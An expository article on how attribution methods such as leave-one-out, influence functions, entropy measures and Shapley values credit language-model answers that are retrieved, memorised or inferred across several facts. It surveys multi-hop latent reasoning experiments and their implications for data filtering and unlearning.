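# Attributing answers that a language model composes from several facts or infers by reasoning

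## What do "retrieved", "memorised" and "inferred" mean, and what does an attribution score measure?

Attribution methods trace a language model's answer to its sources by scoring how much each passage in the prompt, or each document in the training data, contributed to it. If one text states the answer, that text should get most of the credit. But the model reaches many answers by combining several facts, with no single text that states the result, and many sources may then each get a small score.

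The question "Where was Ana's closest friend born?" can be answered from two facts, called premises, "Ana's closest friend is Bo" and "Bo was born in Lima". Bo, whom the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that links them. If a search system adds a document containing the sentence "Ana's closest friend was born in Lima" to the prompt, and the model copies "Lima" from it, the answer is retrieved. If that sentence was in the training data instead, and the model recalls it from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the answer is memorised. If no text the model draws on states where Ana's closest friend was born, and the model has to combine the premises, the answer is inferred.

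Papers use these terms differently. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) also uses "retrieval" for recall from the weights. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) reserves "memorisation" for near word-for-word reproduction and uses "comprehension" for associations that still hold after a paraphrase. For attribution, both count as memorised, because in each case some training text stated the answer.

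An answer inferred from several premises counts as inferred whether those premises are in the prompt or in the model's weights. A model that finds both premises in its prompt still has to infer "Lima", but models combine facts from the prompt far more reliably than facts from memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on chains of facts from the Wikidata knowledge base, with written reasoning switched off. In one condition, the prompt gave the facts under invented names, among sixteen decoy chains. In the other, the model had to recall the facts from its weights, and the test included only chains whose facts it could answer individually. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models combined two facts from the prompt every time, but combined two facts from memory in only 37 to 64 per cent of cases.

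### When the inference happens

A model that reasons in writing might write "Ana's closest friend is Bo, and Bo was born in Lima" before it answers, so that anyone can read the steps. It can also combine the premises inside the network, after the question arrives and before the first word of the answer, which is called latent reasoning. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post from January 2026, tested this with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The post reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of such two-step questions right with no written reasoning, against 9.7 per cent for the much older GPT-4. Controlled experiments with invented facts, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), confirm that latent reasoning occurs, at least when only one of the two facts is invented.

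The remaining possibility is that the network joins the two premises during training and stores "Ana's closest friend, born in Lima" as a single association, which it later looks up. The slides of a 2023 talk by Evans, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, present this and step-by-step recall at question time as two candidate mechanisms for the same behaviour. They also describe a thought experiment in which one model is trained on "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A implies C", and a second is trained on only the first two statements. We assume that the second model deduces the third statement. Evans's intuition is that the two models will then behave alike with respect to "A implies C" and have similar internal representations. If so, an observer who looks only at the finished model cannot tell whether it memorised the conclusion or inferred it.

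Some training methods deliberately produce stored conclusions. In *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) point out that ordinary training raises the probability of the statements in the data, but not necessarily of what follows from them. For example, a model may fail to say how old Charlie Chaplin was when he died, but answer correctly when the prompt gives the years of his birth and death. Their method has the model write out the implications of a document, keeps those that look true and consistent, and trains the model on them. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) uses a similar step, in which a frozen copy of a model lists the implications of a passage and up to thirty of them are used for training along with the passage.

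Such methods make the labels harder to interpret. Once a model has added "Ana's closest friend was born in Lima" to its own training set, the answer is memorised by the definition above because a training text states it, even though it came from an inference. If the network had already combined the premises without such a sentence in the data, the answer counts as inferred by its sources, even though the network only recalls it when asked. The labels "memorised" and "inferred" describe the texts behind an answer, and they match what the network does at question time only if it did not combine the premises earlier.

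It is uncertain how often ordinary training combines facts by itself. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on short biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. They then asked when somebody's closest friend was born, a question close to the Ana and Bo one. The models answered 97 per cent of questions about single facts and almost none that needed two. Adding training text that already combined two facts about some of the people raised accuracy on two-fact questions about those people to as much as 76 per cent, but accuracy for everyone else stayed at about one per cent. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra text taught associations tied to particular people, which are close to stored conclusions, rather than a general skill of combining facts. Their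 GPT-2 models had at most 774 million parameters, so the result is weak evidence about Gemini 3 Pro, but it shows that a model can reliably recall both premises and still fail to infer the conclusion.

Retrieved and memorised answers also overlap, because the same fact can be in both the prompt and the weights. *Cited but Unused* (2026) compared claims a model already held with claims it took from a supplied passage. While the passage was in the prompt, the measured signals told the two apart no better than chance. Asking again without the passage was more informative, but the two groups still overlapped considerably. The models produced the same value for 33 to 84 per cent of the claims they already held, depending on the model, and for 10 to 60 per cent of those that came from the passage.

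Evans (2026) writes in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* that often nobody knows for sure whether a model worked out an answer or remembered it. The usual precaution is to choose questions that are unlikely to be answered directly in any text, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born.

### What a score measures

The plainest way to find out whether a text mattered is to take it away. Suppose a prompt holds both premises and the sentence "Bo plays the trumpet", and the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.90. Without the trumpet sentence the probability stays at 0.90. Without either one of the premises it drops to, say, 0.05. The leave-one-out effect of a source is this change, so each premise scores 0.85 and the trumpet sentence scores 0. (The premises' scores add up to 1.70, more than the 0.90 there was to explain, because each premise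 needs the other. Shapley values, which average a source's effect over all subsets of the remaining sources, are one way to divide such joint credit.)

For a passage in the prompt, this test requires one more run of the model. Training documents are harder to test because their effect is already in the weights, so the experimenter has to train the model again without the document. Modern pretraining sets hold at least hundreds of millions of documents, according to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of data filtering, and nobody can retrain a large model once for each of them.

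Influence functions, a statistical tool from the 1970s, estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, derive them by giving one document an adjustable extra weight ε in the training objective. They then ask how the best-fitting parameters would move as ε moves away from zero. Removing one document out of N corresponds to ε = −1/N. A straight-line approximation gives the shift in the parameters, and the chain rule of calculus turns that shift into a change in the answer. In the form that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, the influence of a training document z on a query q (here the question together with the answer "Lima") is

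$$I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here θ* are the trained parameters and L is the loss, which is low when the model gives a text high probability. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss.

The last factor in the formula is the document gradient. It lists how the loss on "Bo was born in Lima" would change if each parameter were increased slightly. Training on the document moves the parameters in the opposite direction to this gradient, so the gradient shows how the document would change them.

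The inverse Hessian in the middle adjusts that push for the effect of all the other documents. A single document's push moves the parameters a long way where the loss is nearly flat, but hardly at all where the loss curves steeply, because there the rest of the data holds them in place.

The first factor, the query gradient, measures how strongly the loss on the answer "Lima" depends on each parameter. The product of all three factors is large when training on the document changed parameters that the answer depends on, and near zero when it changed only other parameters.

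A positive score means that removing the document would make "Lima" less likely. The same formula appears with a minus sign in papers that measure how adding a document changes the loss. The scores contain errors because the Hessian of a large model is too big to invert exactly, and because the derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss, which it rarely does.

Grosse and colleagues explain that an influence of 1 means that adding one more copy of the document to the training set raises the log-probability of the whole answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Long answers have more log-probability to gain than short ones, so Ruis and colleagues divide each score by the answer's information content, −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave the answer. Information content is measured in nats, and an answer with probability 0.5 has 0.69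 nats.

### How to measure the spread of credit

An answer's attribution profile is the set of scores for all its sources. A profile is diffuse when no small group of sources receives most of the credit, and diffuseness can be measured in several ways.

If ten sources have attribution scores that add up to 1, a concentrated profile could be one where the first source scores 0.82 and the other nine score 0.02 each. In a flat profile, every source scores 0.10. The simplest summary is the top k sources' share of the total score. For k = 2, that share is 0.84 in the concentrated profile and 0.20 in the flat one.

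Entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, takes into account the share pᵢ of every source i in the profile. For the concentrated profile, the large source contributes 0.82 × 0.198 = 0.163 and the nine small ones contribute 9 × 0.02 × 3.912 = 0.704, for a total of 0.867 nats. For the flat profile, H is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. Raising e to the power H gives the effective number of sources, which is the number of equal sources that would produce the same entropy.

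| Profile | Top-2 share | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of sources | Entropy ÷ ln 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source at 0.82, nine at 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.867 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| Ten sources at 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.303 | 10 | 1.00 |

The last column divides the entropy by its largest possible value, which makes profiles of different lengths easier to compare. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses this normalised form for the steps of written reasoning and treats higher values as more diffuse attributions, but notes that the division corrects only partially for longer chains. Small scores can also contribute disproportionately to entropy. In the concentrated profile, the nine scraps hold 18 per cent of the credit but supply four fifths of the entropy. Over millions of documents, many tiny and possibly meaningless scores could make the credit look widely shared even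 when an answer has one dominant source.

A third summary suits profiles of that size and describes only the highest scores. If the number of sources with a score near x falls off as x^(−α), the scores follow a power law, and plotting that number against x on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope −α. A small α means a heavy tail, in which a few sources score far higher than the rest. Grosse and colleagues fitted power laws to the 500 highest scores from a scan of more than five million training sequences. For three of their queries, α was between 2.1 and 2.6, low enough that the fitted distribution has no finite standard deviation.

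The summaries can lead to different conclusions from the same data. In a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top one per cent of sequences held between 12 and 52 per cent of the positive influence, which they describe as highly sparse. But with millions of sequences, one per cent is still tens of thousands. The percentages also exclude negative scores, which belong to documents that made the answer less likely. Grosse and colleagues call the measure very crude and suspect that it understates the concentration. In their 52-billion-parameter model, none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence with an influence above 1, and they concluded that the answers came from the combined contributions of many examples. A claim that influence is diffuse therefore means little unless the reader knows which summary it is based on and how negative scores were treated.

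### Does a diffuse profile show inference?

Some researchers treat the spread of credit as a possible sign of how the model got its answer. Grosse and colleagues found a wide spread, which they take to suggest that typical model behaviour does not come from directly memorising a handful of sequences. Ruis and colleagues hypothesise that a model should rely heavily on the few documents containing the information when it recalls an answer, but draw a little from each of many documents when it reasons in a general way. In the second case, the same documents should also help with many different questions.

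The Lima example gives some reason to doubt that widely spread credit indicates inference. Suppose one training document states each premise and the two share the credit equally. The answer is inferred, and its effective number of sources is 2, lower than in the concentrated toy profile. Now suppose that ten web pages repeat "Ana's closest friend was born in Lima" and the model learned equally from all of them. That answer is memorised, and its effective number of sources is 10. Spread and inference are therefore not linked by definition. Any link would depend on the properties of real models and training data, and only experiments can establish it.

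The question matters to an auditor, someone who checks what a model knows and where it learned it. Most frontier laboratories use at least basic filtering of training data as part of their safety work, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). *Deep Ignorance* describes a pipeline that filters individual documents to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of a model. The pipeline first counts blocklisted terms in each document and passes those with two or fewer, about 92 per cent of the pretraining set, without further review. Such a filter can remove a document that states a dangerous conclusion, but it is much less effective when no document states the conclusion and the premises are spread across separate, harmless-looking documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) raises the concern that a model could piece together censored knowledge from hints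 scattered across the remaining documents.

A developer might filter out every known statement of where Ana's closest friend was born and find that the model still answers "Lima". The filter may have missed a copy, since unwanted text often sits inside otherwise benign documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes. In that case the developer needs a better filter. If the model inferred the answer, even a filter that caught every statement of it would not have helped, and the developer has to remove one of the premises.

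The same choice arises when developers try to remove a fact from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, report that a model which no longer recalls an unlearned fact directly can often still infer it from related facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses this problem with a stricter standard, under which a method deeply unlearns a fact only if nobody could deduce it, by a given set of rules, from the facts the model retains. To make a model deeply unlearn where Ana's friend comes from, a developer must make it forget either that Bo is the friend or that Bo comes from Lima, and the model will also lose any other answers that depended on the forgotten fact.

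## When can we be sure that a model inferred an answer?

To test whether diffuse credit goes with inference, an experimenter needs answers that the model certainly inferred, and needs evidence of this other than the attribution scores. Ordinary questions rarely allow such certainty. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have first identified John Lennon, but "Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" also appear together on many web pages, and that association is enough to produce the answer. Researchers call it a shortcut when a model reaches the right answer without using the premises.

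There are two main ways to rule out shortcuts. An experimenter can invent the facts, so that no text on the web states the conclusion, and put the two premises in separate training documents, so that the model never sees them together. Alternatively, the experimenter can use real facts and discard every question whose two ends (here, the song and the wife) might have appeared together in a training text. Invented facts give a stronger guarantee, but the model learns them artificially. Using real facts leaves the model unchanged, but the experimenter has to guess what was in the training data, which outsiders usually can't search.

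In this literature each fact in a chain is a "hop", so the question about "Imagine" is a two-hop question.

### Invented facts

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans made up 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") and its answer, both with and without the steps written out, to teach the models how to combine facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the individual facts, each in thirty paraphrases, and the two-hop question appeared only in the test.

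The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly. They also did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city straight away.

Training can raise the probability a model gives to the correct city without improving its accuracy, if another city remains more probable. Balesni and colleagues checked for this in Llama and Qwen by comparing the loss on the correct city with the loss on a city taken from a different test question. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, so the models never gave the correct city a noticeably higher probability than the other one.

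One possible reason for the failure was the order in which the network stores the facts. Text passes through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. If the marriage is stored in a higher layer than the birthplace, the network identifies Hay as the spouse too late to look up where Hay was born. To test this, the researchers trained the marriages into layers 0 to 12 of Llama and the birthplaces into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. Storage in random order would also have put about half of the pairs in the right order, so order alone could hardly explain a score at chance. An extra training signal that pushed the network to represent the spouse internally worked on the training chains but not on new ones.

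Two changes to the set-up did produce latent answers. The first was to put both premises in the same training document. Llama then answered some of the two-hop questions without written steps, although unrelated text between the two facts could lower its accuracy. (It also succeeded without fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt.) But the same-document result is hard to interpret. Balesni and colleagues suggest that when "Russ" and "Showing" occur in one document, training teaches the model to predict the second name directly from the first. The model could then go from Russ to Showing without using Hay. Judged by its sources, the answer still counts as inferred because no text states it, but the model may not have reasoned to reach it.

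The second change was to invent only one of the two facts. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked for facts about her favourite language, such as who created it. The model could have learned from its pretraining data that Martin Odersky created Scala. Across 17 sets of facts, it recalled the invented fact more than 99 per cent of the time and the real one about 65 per cent of the time, and it gave the right combined answer in about 20 per cent of cases. If the model can combine only facts that it knows, it succeeded in roughly 30 per cent of the cases where it knew both, and some of those answers will be lucky guesses.

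Nadia doesn't exist, so no text outside the experiment connects her with Odersky, and the loss on the correct answers was well below the loss on random ones. Balesni and colleagues therefore regard this as definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning. The experiment also gives attribution researchers a clean set of inferred answers, once they discard the four in five that the model got wrong. Balesni and colleagues could not say why one real fact makes such a difference. Fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining, but it isn't obvious why a model could then combine a fact learned in fine-tuning with one learned in pretraining.

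### Invented facts learned in pretraining

The small models that Karmim and colleagues studied learned all the biographical facts in pretraining and still failed to combine them, so fine-tuning can't explain this failure.

The invented people were split into two populations, and each person's friend and enemy came from that person's own population. The pretraining data contained plain biographies of everyone, but it contained text combining two facts only for the first population. The models were then fine-tuned on questions about three quarters of the first population and tested on the remaining quarter and on the second population.

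Two-hop accuracy for the first population depended heavily on how the combined text was worded. When the text always named the bridge entity, in sentences like "Zinedine's closest friend, Thierry, was born in …", accuracy stayed at 2 per cent. Sentences that left Thierry out raised it to 54 per cent, and the same content as bare triples of subject, relation and object raised it to 71 per cent. The GPT-2 models reached their best score, 76 per cent, with a mixture of all these forms. None of the forms helped with the second population.

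The researchers concluded that the models learned no general rule, but the GPT-2 results are weaker evidence for this because the combined text crowded out some of the plain biographies. In several conditions the GPT-2 models had learned fewer than half of the single facts about the second population, which would have lowered their two-hop scores even if they had learned a general rule. A Llama-style network of similar size gives a cleaner comparison. After training on triples that left out the friend, it had learned 99 per cent of the single facts about the second population, yet it correctly answered only 1 per cent of two-hop questions about that population, compared with 77 per cent about the first. The models also failed at three-hop questions about both populations. This is further evidence against a general rule, though a weak rule might work for two hops and fail at three.

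The correct answers in the first population are risky test cases for attribution, because the model may well have memorised them in pretraining. The test questions were new to the fine-tuning, but a pretraining sentence that combines two facts and leaves out the friend's name, such as "Zinedine's closest friend was born in …", already states the conclusion. This would also explain why text that named Thierry did not help, since the model could predict the birth date from Thierry's name without connecting it with Zinedine. An experimenter who labelled all of these answers "inferred" would be testing an attribution score against the wrong labels.

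### Real facts without shortcuts

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on facts learned in ordinary pretraining. One example question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because those words often appear near Johansson's name, or because they are a common answer to questions about the Olympics. The test set, SOCRATES, leaves out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training, as well as questions that models could guess.

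When the bridge entity was a country, the best models, which were of GPT-4o's generation from 2024, combined the facts 80 per cent of the time. When it was a year, as in the Johansson example, they did so only 5 per cent of the time. An average over the whole test set would be a poor summary of their performance, because the result depends heavily on the type of bridge entity.

The January 2026 tests with Tesla's age at death also use numbers to link facts. An age or atomic number identifies an element, a US state or the winner of a prize in a certain year. Few texts are likely to connect the two ends of such a chain, and always giving the most common answer would score under 5 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 per cent on two hops, which suggests that models have become much better at the kind of question that earlier models failed, although the two test sets differ too much for a direct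 comparison. It scored 34 per cent on three hops, with questions such as "When was the Best Actress winner for a film released in (1900 + the atomic number of gold) born?" At four hops, every model was at or near chance.

Those scores depend partly on filler text. The tester added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. They contain no information, but the model can keep computing while it processes them. Without the numbers, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46 and 18 per cent. The model also has no setting that turns off written reasoning, so the tester counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong. The tester estimated a little under a 10 per cent chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the results.

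Detkov and colleagues used a looser filter for their Wikidata chains. They removed a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that weren't neighbours in it, or if the name of one entity contained the name of a later one. Two people can appear together on many web pages without being linked in Wikidata, so shortcuts may explain some of the correct answers the models gave when combining two facts from memory. Such shortcuts are less likely in longer chains, and the same models scored 12 per cent or less on chains of four or more hops.

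GPT-6 Astra has since far exceeded this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast from the same suite of tasks had a median of 7 minutes by 2028. The tasks on which Astra's performance is much higher include those that need sequential steps, such as multi-hop look-up.

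A smaller test gives a better idea of where the limits are. The tester wrote 24 questions by hand and put each one to both Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at least twenty times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning text for any of the replies. One group of questions asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after. The easiest version names Belgrade, and harder versions replace the name with increasingly long descriptions. The first describes it as the national capital farthest down the Danube, the next also describes the Danube as the longest river through Ulm, and the one after that also describes Ulm as Einstein's birthplace.

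| Starting point in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% |

Probably no web page connects Einstein's birthplace with boron by way of an airport, so Astra is very unlikely to have taken a shortcut straight to the answer. But it may have skipped a step. For instance, it could associate Einstein directly with the Danube, without using the fact that he was born in Ulm. A correct answer to a long chain shows that the model combined some facts, but not which ones. An experimenter who expects an attribution method to credit the fact about Ulm could therefore wrongly blame the method when it doesn't.

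### Why the results differ

Experiments in artificial worlds suggest that a model's ability to connect two facts depends a lot on whether it has already used the second fact as the second step of an inference. This may explain why GPT-4o can't connect Russ to Showing, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B sometimes connects Nadia to Odersky.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer network from scratch on a world of abstract entities and relations. The training data included every individual fact, but its two-hop combinations used only one group of them, here called the practised facts. The network first memorised the combinations in its training data. After much longer training, it reached perfect accuracy on new combinations of practised facts. It also improved on combinations in which only the second fact was practised, though later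 and less completely. Accuracy stayed near chance whenever the second fact was not practised, however long training continued.

Their explanation depends on which layers learn a fact. When a network learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a single fact, the lower layers can get from Hay to Showing, and the upper layers only have to pass the result to the output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers get from Russ to Hay, so the upper layers would have to supply Hay's birthplace, which they have never learned.

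This account fits most of the results above. In the test chains of Balesni and colleagues, no training question had used Hay's birthplace as a second step. The same is true of everyone in the second population of Karmim and colleagues, because friends and enemies never crossed between populations. Scala's creator, however, has probably come up in pretraining text that reached Scala indirectly, through a company or a piece of software written in it. The gap between countries and years in SOCRATES may have a similar cause, since writers often go from a person to a country and then to a fact about that country, but less often do the same with a year. This last explanation is speculation, because nobody has counted how often such passages occur in these models' training data.

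Zhang and colleagues' experiment also shows that knowledge tied to particular entities can still support inference. The network could use only practised second facts, but it combined them with first facts in ways that no training text had shown it. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) contrasts a general rule that works for every entity with solutions that depend on the two-hop examples in the training set. These solutions include stored answers and a second hop that works only for entities that have served as bridges before. A stored answer is memorised, but a correct answer to a new combination is inferred, even if the second hop works for few entities. If a model fails on unfamiliar people, as in Karmim and colleagues' second population, it has not learned the general rule, but the failure doesn't show which of the narrower solutions it found.

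Architecture also matters. If the upper layers lack facts that the lower layers hold, running the text through the same layers twice lets the second pass use every fact available to the first. Zhang and colleagues built such a looped network, and it generalised to every type of two-hop question in their world. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discusses reports that GPT-6 Astra has a looped design, which might account for its lead on long chains. OpenAI has attributed the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to the loop.

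Looping does not guarantee success, though. Zhang and Chen trained networks on facts about two separate sets of entities but gave two-hop examples for only one set. An ordinary network, a plain looped one and a published looped variant each answered at most 1.2 per cent of two-hop questions about the other set correctly. Zhang and Chen note that a looped network can succeed when it sees many more two-hop examples for each single fact. They then designed three looped networks that feed the bridge entity into the second pass in the same form as an input word. When training scored only the final answer of each sentence, two of the three answered almost all two-hop questions about the other set correctly.

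Language models, however, learn to predict every word. Under that kind of training, the best of the three designs reached an average peak of 78 per cent and then got worse. Its six runs ended between 14 and 86 per cent, although the network still recalled both single facts during the decline. The ability to infer can thus appear late in training and then fade. An experimenter who wants to know where the answers came from has to test the exact version of the model that gave them, not an earlier or later one.

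In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on chains of two, three and four hops. The models could learn the task, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. Presenting the material in a planned order reduced the need for data but did not remove it.

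In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch on one to two trillion tokens (words or word pieces) of web text. Each test prompt contained all the facts needed: the birth years of three people, and statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The models then had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would score 33.3 per cent. Only the 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design for language models, scored clearly higher, at about 50 per cent, and they lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

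Models generally combine facts from the prompt more easily than facts from memory, so networks like these would probably do even worse on facts stored in their weights. We can conclude little from this about today's largest models. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that connected Nadia to Odersky, was trained on about fifteen times as many tokens as Allen-Zhu's networks of the same size.

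### What the designs leave open

The designs exclude different explanations for a right answer, and the strictest of them produces no latent answers to study.

| Design | What it excludes | What could still explain a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts in separate documents | Texts that state the conclusion or bring the premises together | Written steps; without them, models stayed at chance |
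| Two invented facts in one document | Texts that state the conclusion | A direct association between the first and last entity |
| One invented and one real fact | Texts that connect the first and last entity | A conclusion stored during training |
| Combined text about some invented people | For those people, very little | Conclusions that the model read in pretraining |
| Real facts, filtered for shared texts | Known or likely shortcuts | Texts that the filter missed; stored conclusions |
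| Real facts with arbitrary numerical links | Nearly all shortcuts | Skipped steps; hidden written reasoning |

Even the Nadia experiment doesn't establish when the model combined the facts. Training on "Nadia's favorite programming language is Scala" changes how the network represents Nadia. If the change makes that representation more like the one for Scala, it could also add other information about Scala, including that Odersky created it. The model would then retrieve Odersky from Nadia in a single look-up when asked. The answer would still count as inferred, but the inference would have happened during fine-tuning.

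The number of possible conclusions makes it less plausible, as a general explanation, that a model stores them in advance. In the world that Zhang and Chen built, each set has 500 entities with ten facts each, which gives 5,000 facts but 50,000 two-hop chains, and would give 500,000 three-hop chains. A network that stored its conclusions in advance would need ten times as many associations for every extra hop, nearly all of them for questions that nobody will ask. A model might well store the creator of somebody's favourite language, since that is closely related to the subject of the training sentence, but it is much less likely to have stored the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the name of an airport downstream from Einstein's birthplace.

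An experimenter can rule out stored conclusions by supplying one premise only in the prompt. Suppose the experimenter invents a person called Ana, writes "Ana's closest friend is Marie Curie" in the prompt, and then asks where Ana's closest friend was born. The model learned Curie's birthplace in training but first sees the fact about Ana in the prompt, so it has to combine the two when it answers. This complicates attribution, because the experimenter needs one method to score the prompt, another to score the training data, and a way to put both sets of scores on a common scale.

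## How is credit divided when several facts are needed together?

Leave-one-out scores count the same loss twice when an answer requires two sources together, as it does with the premises about Ana and Bo. When two sources contain the same fact, the scores give too little credit instead, because removing either source alone changes nothing and both get 0.

A fairer division has to take into account what the model would answer after training on other subsets of the documents. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, treat training as a cooperative game, in which the documents are players and every subset S of them earns a score v(S). Let v(S) be 1 if a model trained on S answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let zᵢ be 1 if document i is in S and 0 if it isn't. (We assume that the model also trains on a large, fixed body of other text, since a few sentences alone wouldn't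 teach it English.)

### Two documents

Suppose one document contains "Ana's closest friend is Bo", another contains "Bo was born in Lima", and the model needs both. Then v = z₁z₂, which is 1 only if both documents are in the training set. Removing either one takes v from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out effect of 1.

To find the Shapley values, put the documents in a random order, add them to the training set one at a time, and credit each with the change in v when it joins. A document's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Here the document that joins second always gets 1 and the other gets 0, so each averages 1/2. For n documents, the same average can be written as a sum over subsets:

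$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Ghorbani and Zou justify this formula with three conditions. A document that never changes the score should get a value of zero. Two documents that always change the score by the same amount should get the same value. If the score is a sum of separate scores, a document's value should be the sum of its values under each of them. Up to a constant factor, only this formula meets all three conditions. The factor 1/n makes the values add up to the total gain from training on all the documents.

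Now suppose that both documents state "Ana's closest friend was born in Lima". Either is enough, so v = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂. Both leave-one-out effects are 0. Whichever document is added first gets all the credit, so the Shapley values are again 1/2 and 1/2. An answer inferred from two premises and an answer memorised from two copies therefore have the same Shapley values.

The interaction between the documents does tell the two answers apart. It is the joint effect of the pair minus their separate effects:

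$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the two premises and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the two copies. The calculation also works with probabilities. If "Lima" has a probability of 0.90 with both premises and 0.05 otherwise, each premise has a Shapley value of 0.425 and their interaction is +0.85.

### Twenty documents

Most facts that a language model knows appear in more than one document. Suppose that ten documents contain the premise about Ana's friend, ten others contain the premise about Bo's birthplace, and the model needs at least one of each. Calling the two groups A and B, we get

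$$v_{\text{inferred}} = \Big[1-\prod_{i\in A}(1-z_i)\Big]\Big[1-\prod_{j\in B}(1-z_j)\Big]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the training set has at least one copy of that premise. For comparison, suppose that twenty documents all state where Ana's closest friend was born:

$$v_{\text{memorised}} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{20}(1-z_i)$$

In both situations, removing any one document leaves the answer intact, so all forty leave-one-out effects are 0. The Shapley values are also equal. Copies of the same premise are interchangeable, and swapping the two premises doesn't change the formula, so the twenty premise documents share the total of 1 equally. Each gets 1/20, as does each of the twenty statements of the conclusion. The effective number of sources is therefore 20 in both situations, and any other summary of the scores, such as entropy or top-k share, is also the same for both.

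Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, prove a more general version for classifiers. If the training points fall into groups of m interchangeable points, and losing a whole group lowers performance by ρ, then every leave-one-out value is 0 and every Shapley value is ρ/m. They conclude that a single number per point cannot represent how its value depends on the other points. In one of their data-selection tests, with ten groups and room for ten points, the ten points with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0 groups, while a method that accounted for the points already chosen covered 9.7.

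The two answers respond differently when documents are removed together. Deleting all ten copies of one premise eliminates the inferred answer, but deleting any ten of the twenty statements leaves ten that still support the memorised one. Adding up individual scores misses this difference. For both answers, the ten leave-one-out effects sum to 0 and the ten Shapley values sum to 1/2, whereas the actual loss is 1 for the inferred answer and 0 for the memorised one.

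With twenty documents, the interaction of a pair depends on which other documents are in the training set. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, describe several ways to average over these possibilities. The one closest to the Shapley value, called the Shapley interaction index, takes each set T of other documents and gives it the weight

$$\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}$$

A document from group A and one from group B have an interaction of +1 if T is empty. If T contains a copy of either premise, at least one of the two documents adds nothing, so the interaction is 0. Only the empty set contributes to the index, with weight 18!/19!, so the index is +1/19. For two statements of the conclusion, the interaction is −1 if T is empty and 0 otherwise, so the index is −1/19.

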